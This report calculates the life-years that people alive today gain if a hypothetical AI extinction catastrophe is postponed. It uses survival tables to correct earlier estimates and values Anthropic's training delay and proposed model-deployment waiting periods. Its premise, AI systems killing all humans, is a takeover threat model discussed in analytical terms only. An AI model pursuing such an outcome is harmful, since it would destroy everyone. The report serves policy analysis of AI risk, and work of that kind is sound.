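# How many life-years people alive today gain when an AI extinction catastrophe is postponed

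## Counting the years that people alive today have left

An AI extinction catastrophe is a hypothetical event in which AI systems kill every human. Experts disagree about how likely it is and when it might happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is almost certain if anyone builds an AI far more capable than people, and they want nations to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Others have called for a pause. A ban that held permanently would prevent the catastrophe. A pause might also prevent it if people used the time to make AI safe, or it might only delay it.

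Postponing the catastrophe still has value because people go on living in the meantime, but everyone alive today will eventually die, with or without AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that 170,000 people now die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. A postponement therefore helps only people who would still be alive on the original date, and only until they die of something else.

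This report measures the benefit in life-years. A life-year is one year lived by one person, in good health or bad. The count includes only people alive now, a standpoint philosophers call person-affecting. It leaves out future generations, whose possible lives supply the usual argument for preventing extinction. Lewis argued in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) that the argument doesn't collapse without those generations, as some people conclude, because billions of premature deaths are a vast harm by themselves. The size of that harm depends on how many years those people had left.

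In the model, if nothing changes, the catastrophe kills everyone then alive at once on a default date T years from now. A postponement of d years moves the catastrophe to T + d, and people die at ordinary rates until then. Here d is the delay to the catastrophe itself, which can be much shorter than a pause in AI development. If a laboratory stops work for six months and later makes up four of them, d is at most two months. The catastrophe has probability p, so the expected gain is the gain in life-years multiplied by p.

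### One person's chances

The calculation starts from a life table, which gives, for each age, the chance of surviving to later ages and the average number of years left. Demographers usually use a period table, which they build by applying the death rates for every age in a single year to an imaginary group of newborns and recording how many are still alive at each birthday. The US health agency CDC describes the result as a "snapshot" of current mortality. It does not account for later improvements in medicine.

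The statistics website GeoRank publishes a table of this kind for the whole world in 2026. Its figures come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the standard source of estimates and projections for world population. Of 1,000 newborns, 974 reach their first birthday, 939 their 30th, 831 their 60th, 490 their 80th and 183 their 90th. The risk of dying is 2.59 percent in the first year of life, falls to 0.06 percent a year around age 12, and then rises to 1.03 percent at 60 and 5.86 percent at 80. The average age at death in the group, called "life expectancy at birth", is 73.8 years.

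Someone who is 30 now has already survived infancy and youth, so the relevant group is the 939 who reached 30. Of those, 831 reach 60, a chance of about 89 percent. The chance of reaching 80 is 52 percent, and of reaching 90 just under 20 percent.

If the catastrophe is postponed from 20 years away to 30, the extra decade falls between this person's ages of 50 and 60. Their chance of being alive drops from 94.9 to 88.6 percent over that decade and averages about 92 percent, so the postponement adds 9.2 years to their expected life. If the catastrophe is instead postponed from 50 years away to 60, the extra decade falls between the ages of 80 and 90. Their chance of being alive drops from 52 to 20 percent over that decade, so the postponement adds only 3.6 years.

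On a graph of a person's chance of being alive over time, each of those gains is the area under the survival curve between the old date and the new one. The whole area under the curve is the person's remaining life expectancy, which is 48.0 years at age 30.

### From one person to 8.3 billion

To do the same for everyone, we need to know how many people there are of each age. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives the UN's projection for July 2026 in five-year age groups. The projected world population is 8.30 billion, with 24 percent under 15 and 11 percent aged 65 or over.

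Each group gets its own survival odds. There are 605 million people aged 35 to 39, for instance, and at current death rates 97 percent of them will be alive in ten years, or 588 million. The 433 million people aged 55 to 59 do worse: 88 percent, or about 380 million. Adding up all 21 groups gives 7.62 billion survivors after ten years. Repeating the sum for other dates gives the number of survivors at any time t, written N(t):

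N(t) = Σ P(x) · l(x + t) / l(x)

Here P(x) is the number of people now aged x, l(x) is the share of newborns who reach age x, and the sum runs over all ages. The sum excludes children born after today, so N(t) can only fall.

The postponement gain, G(T,d), is the number of life-years that today's people live between the old date and the new one. As with the single 30-year-old, it is an area under a curve:

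G(T,d) = ∫ N(t) dt, from t = T to t = T + d

The area from T until the last person alive today has died gives the years at stake, R(T). Preventing the catastrophe entirely would save all of these years, so no postponement can gain more. Postponing it from T by d years gains G(T,d) = R(T) − R(T + d).

N(t) hardly changes over a few months, so the gain from a short postponement is close to d times N(T), and no integral is needed. In a longer postponement, each extra year adds slightly fewer life-years than the one before, because fewer of today's people are still alive.

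| Years from now (t) | People alive today who are still living, N(t), in billions | Life-years they live over the next ten years, in billions | Years at stake, R(t), in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.30 | 80 | 372 |
| 10 | 7.62 | 72 | 292 |
| 20 | 6.78 | 63 | 220 |
| 30 | 5.81 | 53 | 157 |
| 40 | 4.74 | 42 | 104 |
| 50 | 3.60 | 30 | 62 |
| 60 | 2.46 | 19 | 32 |
| 70 | 1.41 | 9.7 | 13 |
| 80 | 0.57 | 3 | 3.3 |
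| 90 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The table is an approximate calculation made for this reference from the two sets of UN-based figures, not a UN product. The gain from a postponement is the sum of the entries in the third column, starting at the row for the default date and continuing for as long as the postponement lasts. If the catastrophe would come in 30 years and is delayed by 20, the gain is 53 + 42 = 95 billion life-years, compared with 157 billion for preventing it altogether. If the catastrophe had a 10 percent chance of happening, the expected gains would be 9.5 billion and 15.7 billion. For dates between the rows, linear interpolation between neighbouring values of N(t) is accurate enough.

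In this calculation, 680 million of the people alive today die in the first decade, or about 186,000 a day. That is consistent with Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day at present, because the group ages over the decade and more of its members die each day. The age data also agree with a separate tally from the same UN revision. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) lists 3,291 million people under 25 in 2025, and the age groups used here for 2026 add up to 3,295 million. Starting from 2025, with 8.2 billion people and a life expectancy near 73, lowers the total from 372 billion life-years to about 365 billion, a difference of 2 percent.

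Applying a single world life table to everyone creates a bias that is harder to remove, because young and old people are concentrated in different regions. Life expectancy is 64.8 years in Africa, where the median age is 19.5, and 79.9 years in Europe, where the median age is 43.1. The world's death rates at age 70 or 80 mostly reflect longer-lived regions, because most people of that age live there. A child in Nigeria would face higher death rates at 70 if conditions there never improved. If death rates stay as they are, the table probably overstates the total by a percent or two.

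### The average number of years left

Dividing 372 billion life-years among 8.30 billion people gives 44.8 years each. Demographers call this the population average remaining years of life. As early as 1944, Hersch proposed counting a population's "potential years of life."

*Life Potential as a Basic Demographic Indicator* (Goerlich Gisbert and Soler Guillén, 2012) uses the same quantity to measure a country's condition in a way that reflects both death rates and ageing. Life expectancy at birth doesn't depend on how old the population is, so it can keep rising in a country where few children are being born and the average person is getting older. The paper instead multiplies the number of people at each age by the remaining life expectancy at that age, and adds up the results. It calls the total a society's life potential and describes it as a kind of biological capital. Dividing the total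 by the population gives the average number of years left.

Life potential and R(0) are the same number, calculated in two ways. The survival table gives R(0) by adding up how many of the people alive today are still alive at each future date. Goerlich Gisbert and Soler Guillén calculate life potential by adding up the years each person has left. Calculating it their way uses a different column of GeoRank's data, the average age at death for people who have reached each age, so it is a useful check on the arithmetic. The total is again 372 billion life-years.

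Longer lives raise the average number of years people have left, and an ageing population lowers it, so the average can rise or fall. Sanderson and Scherbov used historical data and forecasts for Germany, Japan and the United States to show this in their 2005 paper, *Average remaining lifetimes can increase as human populations age*. They argued that people's ages should be measured by the years they have left as well as the years since birth.

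Those studies describe whole populations, which keep gaining young people through births. A fixed group, such as the people alive today, only gets older, so the average number of years its members have left falls. In ten years, the 7.62 billion survivors will have 292 billion life-years left, or 38.3 years each. The average will have fallen by 6.5 years rather than ten, because most of the people who die in the meantime will be old and have few years left, and their deaths raise the average among the survivors.

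### Why the usual shortcut comes out low

The survival table gives an average of 44.8 remaining years per person. Most people who need a quick estimate instead subtract the population's average age from life expectancy at birth, which with the 2026 figures gives 73.8 − 34.3 = 39.5 years. Across 8.3 billion people, the difference is about 44 billion life-years.

The mistake is in the first number. Life expectancy at birth is an average over a whole group of newborns, including those who die in infancy, at 20 and at 50. Someone who is alive at 50 can't be among them. As people get older, the age they can expect to reach rises:

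| Current age | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 75.7 |
| 30 | 78.0 |
| 50 | 80.0 |
| 65 | 82.9 |
| 80 | 88.5 |

Subtracting a person's age from the world's life expectancy can badly underestimate the years they have left. The average 80-year-old has 8.5 years left, but subtraction gives minus 6.2 (last row).

At current death rates, the people alive today will die at an average age of 79.1. Their mean age is 34.3, so they have an average of 44.8 years left. Subtracting their mean age from life expectancy at birth gives the wrong answer, because life expectancy at birth is the average age at death for people who have just been born, not for everyone already alive.

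Three estimates from the literature on extinction risk use some version of the shortcut. Lewis, who needed the figure to estimate the cost of saving a life-year by reducing extinction risk, subtracted a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5. This gave 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years for the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018. Lewis described this step as done "very naively", and the estimate is the furthest off of the three, at 12.3 years per person below the 2026 figure. The shortcut itself accounts for 5.3 of those years. Another 3.7 come from the mean age, which looks too high, since even in 2026, after eight more years of ageing, it is only 34.3. The remaining 3.3 come from the life expectancy. Some of that is real improvement since 2018, but 70.5 was already low, since current UN figures put life expectancy in that year at 72.4.

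Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left. In a footnote, he explains that he subtracted a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of roughly 73 and rounded the result "for simplicity". He compares the 40 years with a possible lifespan of about 1,400 years under advanced medicine. An error of five years hardly matters in that comparison, but it matters more when estimating how many of those 40-odd years a postponement preserves.

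A LessWrong post from April 2026, *estimates of the expected utility gain of ai safety research*, comes closest, at 42.7 years. It subtracts the world's median age, 31.1, from life expectancy at birth, 73.8. The result is close because two errors partly cancel. Starting from life expectancy at birth loses 5.3 years, but subtracting the median age instead of the mean adds back 3.2, since a long tail of older people pulls the mean above the median.

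| Estimate | Starting figure | Age subtracted | Years left per person | Total for 8.3 billion people, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 70.5 | 38 (mean) | 32.5 | 270 |
| Bostrom | about 73 | just over 30 (median) | 40 | 332 |
| April 2026 LessWrong post | 73.8 | 31.1 (median) | 42.7 | 354 |
| Survival table | 79.1 | 34.3 (mean) | 44.8 | 372 |

Valuing a postponement requires knowing how many people alive today will still be alive at that time. The N(t) column gives this number, which even a correct average of remaining years does not. The LessWrong post assumes that everyone lives 42.7 more years and then dies. On that assumption, each year of delay in the 2050s would be worth 8.3 billion life-years, and a year of delay in the 2070s would be worth nothing. In reality, about 2.5 billion of today's people will have died by 2056, and about 3.6 billion will still be alive in 2076.

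### If death rates keep falling

The survival table holds death rates at their 2026 level for the next century, but they will probably fall. World life expectancy was 46.4 years in 1950, and the United Nations expects it to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. Most of today's children will reach old age in the second half of this century, when death rates among old people should be lower than they are now.

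If death rates at every age fall by 0.9 percent a year, a rough recalculation raises the total by roughly 30 billion life-years, to about 400 billion. That is close to four extra years per person, for an average of between 48 and 49. A fall of 0.9 percent a year is about the pace needed to take life expectancy from 73.8 in 2026 to the projected 77.4 in 2054, and the recalculation assumes that the fall continues after that.

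Only about 2 billion of the extra 30 billion life-years fall within the next 30 years, on top of the 215 billion already in the table. Death rates are only slightly lower over the next decade or two, which prevents few deaths, but they are much lower by the time today's children are old. Of the people alive today, about 5.1 billion are still alive in 40 years instead of 4.7 billion, and about 3 billion are still alive in 60 years instead of 2.5 billion.

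This recalculation may overestimate the years people have left, because it assumes that death rates fall equally fast at all ages. Some of the projected rise in life expectancy will come from preventing deaths among infants and toddlers, most of whom have not been born yet. If nobody died before the age of five, world life expectancy at birth would rise by 2.6 years, but more than nine in ten people alive today are already five or older and would gain nothing.

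The LessWrong post allows for a much larger rise in life expectancy. Its middle estimate adds 15 years to everyone's remaining life because life expectancy has grown by about 20 years in the past 60, then rounds the result up to 60 years each, or 498 billion life-years in total. The UN's projection implies a gain of about 4 years over three decades, around two-fifths of the historical pace. An average of 60 remaining years would require far more progress against the diseases of middle and old age than the UN expects.

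Gains in life expectancy can also reverse temporarily. China's Great Famine lowered world life expectancy from 51.6 years in 1958 to 47.8 in 1960, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered it from 72.6 in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021. The United Nations warns in its methodology that projections to 2100 carry "a high degree of uncertainty". This uncertainty has little effect on the result for a catastrophe due within the next 30 years, because switching from fixed to falling death rates raises the value of a year's postponement by at most about 3 percent. For a catastrophe due in the 2080s, the same switch raises the value by a fifth or more, so the table's figures for that decade are better read as a lower estimate.

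## A few days or weeks: a one-day estimate and Anthropic's 2026 training delay

If the catastrophe comes one day later, everyone it would have killed lives one more day. An anonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, used this to estimate the value of a one-day delay. The contributor assumed a 10 percent chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) would cause human extinction. They rounded the world's population up to 10 billion, so the expected gain was 1 billion days of life. They valued each day at about $0.50, based on an estimate of what it costs a charity to save a life, and concluded that delaying AGI by a day was worth roughly $500 million in donations.

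They posted the estimate hoping readers would correct it. The arithmetic is mostly sound, but the population figure needs adjusting and the dollar figure needs some explanation.

### One day for eight billion people

The world has 8.30 billion people, not 10 billion, and not all of them will still be alive on the default date, which could be close. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that would take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). If the catastrophe would follow in late 2028, T is two years, and interpolating in the survival table gives 8.16 billion of today's people still alive then.

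One more day for everyone alive today is 8.16 billion life-days. Multiplying by 10 percent gives 816 million life-days, or about 2.2 million life-years. The contributor's figure of 1 billion life-days, or about 2.7 million life-years, is a little over a fifth higher because it rounds the population up to 10 billion. The expected gain per person is 2.4 hours.

The same steps work for any short postponement:

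expected gain ≈ p × N(T) × d

Here d is in years. The true gain is slightly smaller than the formula gives because some people die of other causes during the postponement. About 186,000 people die each day, and they miss half of the extra day on average, so the formula overstates a one-day gain by about 93,000 life-days out of 8.16 billion. The percentage error grows in proportion to the length of the postponement, reaching about 0.05 percent for six weeks, 0.4 percent for a year and 4 percent for a decade.

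In the estimate, p is the total probability of extinction, set at 10 percent. One commenter read it as a 10 percent chance every day and objected that nobody believes that. Another participant replied with an example in which AGI arrives in 2050 and, with 10 percent probability, 10 billion people die in 2060. If AGI arrives a day later, the deaths also come a day later, and their probability is still 10 percent.

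Eliminating a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe due now would save 10 percent of the life-years at stake, or about 37 billion. That is about 16,000 times the gain from postponing the same risk by a day.

The 2060 example has a different problem for a count of people alive today. Only about 5.4 billion of them would still be living in 2060, and the rest of the 10 billion would be people born after 2026. A day's delay then, with p at 10 percent, gains today's people about 1.5 million life-years. For a catastrophe 30 years away, the figure is 1.6 million, because N(30) is 5.81 billion. That is 30 percent less than a day gained now. (Another commenter's puzzle, that delay seems to save nothing because later populations have just as many years to lose, also depends on counting people not yet born.)

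### The price of a day

The $0.50 comes from GiveWell (2022), a charity evaluator that directs donations mostly to health programmes in poor countries. In November 2022 it had found $300 million of good projects that it did not expect to fund. It "very roughly" estimated that those projects could save more than 30,000 lives, or about $10,000 per life. At $0.50 a day, $10,000 buys 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

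Fifty-five years is a reasonable figure for GiveWell's beneficiaries, since about 49,000 of the 70,000 lives it guessed the first $600 million would save were those of children under five. If each person saved lived another 65 years instead, the price would fall to $0.42 per day of life. With the smaller population and a price of $0.50, one day's delay is worth about $408 million, enough for GiveWell to save about 41,000 lives at $10,000 each.

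The cost of saving a life has a bigger effect on the answer. GiveWell (2021), updated in November 2025, puts the cost at $3,500 to $5,500 for its four top charities, averaged over grants from 2022 to 2024. At those prices a day's delay is worth only $140 million to $225 million. But these are averages for grants already made, and hundreds of millions more would have to go to less efficient projects. GiveWell illustrates this with a hypothetical mosquito-net programme. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves a life for every $5,000. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves a life for every $8,000. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a new donor would pay $8,000. For a sum as large as $400 million, the older figure of $10,000 is probably the better guide.

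Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the later they arrive, would raise the value of a day's delay if the catastrophe is two years away. A critic complained that the post left discounting out. A child saved today will live most of the extra 55 years decades from now, so at a discount rate of 3 percent a year those 55 years count as only 27. This doubles the price of a life-day to about $1. A day gained two years from now loses only 6 percent of its weight, so its value in donations rises from $408 million to about $780 million. If the catastrophe is 30 years away, discounting lowers the value of a day from about $290 million to $240 million.

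One commenter pointed out that there are no "shovel ready projects" that would turn $500 million into a day's delay. The commenter suspected that much cheaper ways to delay dangerous AI exist, but thought that developing them might first require new organisations and years of work. Malaria programmes, by contrast, can use more money to save more lives almost straight away.

The same commenter noted that the $0.50 it costs GiveWell to extend someone's life by a day is very different from what that day is worth. People in the United States would pay far more for another day with a parent or child, and the commenter guessed that healthcare systems in rich countries routinely spend thousands of dollars to postpone a death by a day. GiveWell's price is low because poor countries still have cheap, unfunded ways to save lives. If donors could also buy days of delay for $500 million each, they would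 soon run out of money, and the price of a life-day would rise.

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives its total grants for all of 2025 as $418 million, about the value of a one-day delay. GiveWell expects its 2026 grants to approach or exceed $1 billion, compared with a value of $2.9 billion for a week's delay. If a donor counts only life-years for people alive today and puts p at 10 percent, the most they should pay for a delay is $408 million per day, because above that price GiveWell's unfunded projects are a better use of the money.

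### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text and other data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that the industry should slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, quotes the passage about the delay.

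Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

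Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If the delay postponed a certain catastrophe by the full six weeks, 8.16 billion people would gain 42 days each, or 0.94 billion life-years in total.

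The gap exists mainly because Anthropic's research continues. During the six weeks, its staff can still run experiments and improve their training methods, with help from the models they already have. When pretraining starts in January, the new model will benefit from discoveries that came too late for a November start. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, gives this as a reason not to hold up training. The methods developed during the delay create an "algorithmic overhang" that lets developers make up much of the lost time once training resumes.

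The delay slows Anthropic's research somewhat, because the new model would have helped with it and will now arrive later. This matters more than it would have a few years ago. Lifland and Halstead's group cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounts for most of the increase. But Anthropic's researchers still have the previous model, which is nearly as good. Losing two to three days out of 42 is equivalent to doing research 5 to 7 percent more slowly for six weeks. This is only an illustration, not the AI Futures Project's method, but it shows that a small loss of research speed is enough to account for the project's result.

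The delay also applies to only one company. If a competitor would have built the dangerous system first, Anthropic's six-week delay would not postpone the catastrophe. If Anthropic is ahead, a pause postpones the catastrophe only until its closest competitor catches up.

With a postponement of two to three days, the gain falls from 0.94 billion life-years to between 45 and 67 million, again if the catastrophe is certain. That equals all the remaining years of life of 1.0 to 1.5 million average people. If p is 10 percent, the gain is 4.5 to 6.7 million life-years.

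### Waiting before using each new model

A short mandatory wait can postpone the catastrophe by more than its own length if it applies repeatedly. Amodei proposes legislation requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop its successors. The aim is to stop AI systems from improving one another faster and faster. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

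Lifland estimates how long the waits would delay two milestones: an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. For this estimate, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

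Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. They estimated a delay of 126 days from 60-day waits and 37 days from 14-day waits. Each wait delays developers by less than its full length because they keep working with their best available model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a scathing response to the 14-day commitment, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be needed once AI began improving itself. Six full 14-day waits would total 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37-day estimate.

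The table converts these delays into life-years, using the survival table and a default date two years away. It takes the waiting periods from Lifland's estimates for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, since a system able to kill everyone would probably need broad abilities. It assumes that the catastrophe is delayed by as much as the milestone is.

| Measure | Postponement, d | Life-years gained if the catastrophe is certain | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
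|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, if all of it counted | 42 days | 0.94 billion | 9.4 million | 94 million | 470 million |
| Six-week training delay, as modelled | 2–3 days | 45–67 million | 0.45–0.67 million | 4.5–6.7 million | 22–34 million |
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 4 weeks | 0.63 billion | 6.3 million | 63 million | 310 million |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | 3.5–5 months | 2.4–3.4 billion | 24–34 million | 240–340 million | 1.2–1.7 billion |

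Moving the default date a year earlier or later changes these figures by less than 1 percent. The length of the postponement matters much more, since treating the whole training delay as a postponement of the catastrophe overstates the gain by a factor of 14 to 21. Disagreement about p matters even more, since the highest probability in the table is 50 times the lowest.

Using medians probably makes the modelled gains too low. The formula multiplies by the postponement, d, so the expected gain depends on the average of d across possible outcomes. Lifland describes the results for the 60- to 90-day wait as medians of wide distributions. If a few outcomes involve very long delays, the average will be higher than the median.

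The table also leaves out any safety gained during the delay, which was Anthropic's reason for delaying. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower progress would give work on preventing risks time to keep up. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waiting periods would add less time than that.

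Slowing research directly might come closer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that AI companies spend on making their models more capable. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on this work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the period of runaway AI progress by a year. Companies could keep training models and doing research. If the catastrophe also came a year later, people alive today would gain 8.1 billion life-years with p at 100 percent, or about 810 million with p at 10 percent. That is 120 to 180 times the modelled gain from Anthropic's training delay.

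## Ten more years, starting from different dates

Postponing the catastrophe by ten years gains people alive today 80 billion life-years if it would otherwise happen now, but less than 10 billion if it would otherwise happen in 70 years. Moving that original date by a year barely changes the value of a delay when the catastrophe is only two years away, but the date matters much more when it is decades away.

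To calculate the gain, average the number of people alive at the start and end of the added decade and multiply by ten. For a catastrophe due in 30 years, the survival table has 5.81 billion of today's people alive in 2056 and 4.74 billion in 2066:

G(30,10) ≈ 10 × (5.81 + 4.74) / 2 = 52.75, or about 53 billion life-years

For a catastrophe due in 70 years, the numbers are 1.41 billion in 2096 and 0.57 billion in 2106:

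G(70,10) ≈ 10 × (1.41 + 0.57) / 2 = 9.9 billion life-years

The second answer is slightly too high. Averaging the two ends assumes that people die at an even pace through the decade, but about 460 million die in the first half and 380 million in the second. Calculating each half separately, with 0.95 billion people still alive in 2101, gives 9.7 billion life-years.

| Default date, T | People alive today who are still living then, in billions | Their average age | Years each of them lives in the added decade | Total gain, in billions of life-years | Gain per person alive today, in years |
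|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8.30 | 34 | 9.6 | 80 | 9.6 |
| In 10 years | 7.62 | 42 | 9.5 | 72 | 8.7 |
| In 30 years | 5.81 | 55 | 9.1 | 53 | 6.4 |
| In 50 years | 3.60 | 67 | 8.4 | 30 | 3.6 |
| In 70 years | 1.41 | 79 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 1.2 |

The last column divides the total among all 8.30 billion people alive today, including those who die before the default date and gain nothing. These gains are calculated for a catastrophe that is certain to happen. If p is 10 percent, postponing the catastrophe from 2056 to 2066 adds an expected 5.3 billion life-years, or about eight months per person.

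The gain from a ten-year postponement falls by roughly a billion life-years for each year later the default date is. If the default date is T years away, the gain is about 80 − T billion life-years. For dates up to 70 years away, this estimate is never off by much more than 3 billion.

### Fewer people, and older ones

The gain falls mainly because fewer of today's people are alive to benefit. About five in six will have died by 2096. Of the 2.0 billion children under 15 in Visic's age data, about 1.1 billion will still be alive, and they will make up four-fifths of the survivors.

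The survivors are also older, so a larger share of them die during the added decade. According to GeoRank's *life expectancy*, the chance of dying within a year is 0.7 percent at age 55, 1.9 percent at 67 and 5.3 percent at 79, which are the survivors' average ages in 30, 50 and 70 years. About 840 million of today's people die in the decade that starts in 2036, or 11 percent of those alive at its start. About the same number die in the decade that starts in 2096, but that is 60 percent of those still alive by then.

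Ageing reduces the gain much less than deaths before the default date do, at least until late in the century. If the 1.41 billion people alive today who survive to 2096 lived an average of 9.6 of the next ten years, as today's population does, they would gain 13.5 billion life-years. They would live an average of only 6.9, which lowers the gain by about another 4 billion. If the default date is 30 years away, ageing reduces each survivor's average gain from the added decade by only half a year.

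However, because people alive today are ageing, multiplying N(T) by the length of the postponement becomes less accurate for later start dates. It overstates the gain by only 4 percent for a decade starting now, but by about 45 percent for a decade starting in 2096, for which it gives 14.1 billion life-years.

Falling death rates would increase the gains most for later dates. If death rates fall by 0.9 percent a year, as in the earlier recalculation, the gain rises from about 30 billion to 35 billion life-years for a default date 50 years away, and from just under 10 billion to about 15 billion for one 70 years away. Even then, ten more years starting in 2096 would add only about a fifth as many life-years as ten more years starting now.

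### If everyone had exactly 40 years left

The LessWrong post from April 2026 uses a simpler method to roughly estimate how much good an hour of AI safety research does. It gives a low estimate and a median one. The author also tried a high estimate, in which people live until the heat death of the universe, but gave up when the number became too large to calculate.

The low case assumes that everyone alive today will live exactly 40 more years, for a total of 332 billion life-years, and that extinction is 30 years away. On that date everyone would have ten years left, so a quarter of the total would still be at stake:

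332 × (40 − 30) / 40 = 83 billion life-years

With this method, the life-years at stake fall in a straight line from 332 billion now to zero in 40 years. The survival table gives 157 billion life-years at stake in 30 years, which is 42 percent of its total of 372 billion and nearly twice the post's figure of 83 billion.

The straight line assumes that all 8.3 billion people alive today will still be alive in 2056, although about 2.5 billion of them will have died by then. But it also assumes that each person will have only ten years left to live, while the 5.81 billion survivors in the table have an average of 27.

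An example with two people shows why the survivors have so long left. One has 10 years to live and the other has 70, an average of 40. If a catastrophe happens in 30 years, the first person has already died and loses nothing, while the second loses 40 years. Under the straight-line method, both people have 40 years to live, so each loses 10. The total is then 20 years, half the real loss.

This error can only make the estimated loss too low. If a person has L years left, a catastrophe at T takes L − T years from them, or none if they die before T. The correct method calculates each person's loss and then averages. The straight-line method averages L first and then subtracts T, so people who die before T count as negative losses and lower the estimate. The two methods agree if everyone lives past T.

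The post's figure is also low partly because it rounds the average down to 40 years. With the survival table's average of 44.8 years, the straight line would leave 123 billion life-years at stake in 30 years. The rounding accounts for about 40 billion of the 74 billion life-years missing from the post's figure, and ignoring the differences between people accounts for the other 34 billion.

For a catastrophe 50 years away, the low-case method gives zero because it treats everyone alive today as dead by then. In the survival table, 3.6 billion of them are still alive, with about 17 years left each, so 62 billion life-years are at stake. Using the correct average of 44.8 years would still give zero, because it is also less than 50.

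Under the same assumption, each decade of postponement before 2066 adds 83 billion life-years, and later decades add none. That figure is 4 percent too high for a decade starting now and 57 percent too high for one starting in 2056.

### What the correction does to the value of research

The post's low case assumes that 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1 percent chance of lowering the final risk by 1 percent. The expected gain is one ten-thousandth of the 83 billion life-years, which is 8.3 million, or 830 per researcher. Each researcher then saves about 40 life-years per year of work, which is treated as one life in the post. The author notes that this is slightly worse than giving £3,000 a year to charity, which saves 1.2 lives a year according to Effective Altruism UK.

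With 157 billion life-years at stake, a year of research saves about 78 life-years, or 1.75 average remaining lifetimes, so the researcher now saves more than the donor. The researcher's lead is smaller in life-years than in lives, because the donor saves 66 life-years a year at 55 years per life, the figure used earlier for GiveWell's beneficiaries.

In the median case, extinction is ten years away and everyone has 60 years left, because the author expects life expectancy to keep rising quickly. The straight line leaves 415 billion of 498 billion life-years at stake (83 percent), and the survival table leaves 292 billion of 372 billion (78 percent). Few people die in those ten years, so the straight line adds little error. The median estimate is too high mainly because 60 years is too long.

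The median case also includes people not yet born, whom a count of people alive today would leave out. For each of the ten years before extinction, the post adds 8.93 billion life-years, or about 81 million extra people living 110 years each. It gets the 110 years by starting from today's life expectancy and adding about a third of a year for every year lived. These additions bring the total to about 500 billion life-years.

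The post adds 81 million people a year, which is roughly the world's population growth, or births minus deaths. But it also assumes that nobody alive today dies in the next ten years, so to be consistent it should add every birth. The United Nations estimates that mothers under 18 had 4.7 million babies in 2024, about 3.5 percent of all births, which implies about 134 million births that year. If births stay at that level and death rates don't change, the children born over the next decade will have roughly 93 billion life-years left at the end of it. The post's figure of 89.3 billion is close because it counts too few children but overestimates how long each will live.

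Extending the median case to later dates would cause a bigger problem, because the post's assumed growth of 1 percent a year would bring the world population to about 15 billion by the mid-2080s. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects a peak of around 10.3 billion at about that time.

The median case assumes that 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50 percent chance of lowering the risk by 5 percent. They save an expected 12.5 billion life-years, or a million per researcher for each year of work. At 40 years per life, that is one life for every five minutes of work. If we count only people alive today and use the survival table, each researcher saves about 580,000 life-years per year, or one average remaining lifetime for about every ten minutes of work.

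These corrections roughly double the low estimate and cut the median estimate by about 40 percent, but a year of work still saves about 7,400 times as many life-years in the median case as in the low case. Most of that difference comes from guesses about how much of the risk the research removes, which are one part in 10,000 in the low case and one part in 40 in the median case, a factor of 250. The author says that all the numbers have "gigantic error bars" and expects some safety research to do net harm. When a commenter asked whether most researchers work on product safety, the author suggested that anyone who thinks only 200 of today's 2,000 or so researchers do useful work should adjust the estimate.

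### A constant death rate

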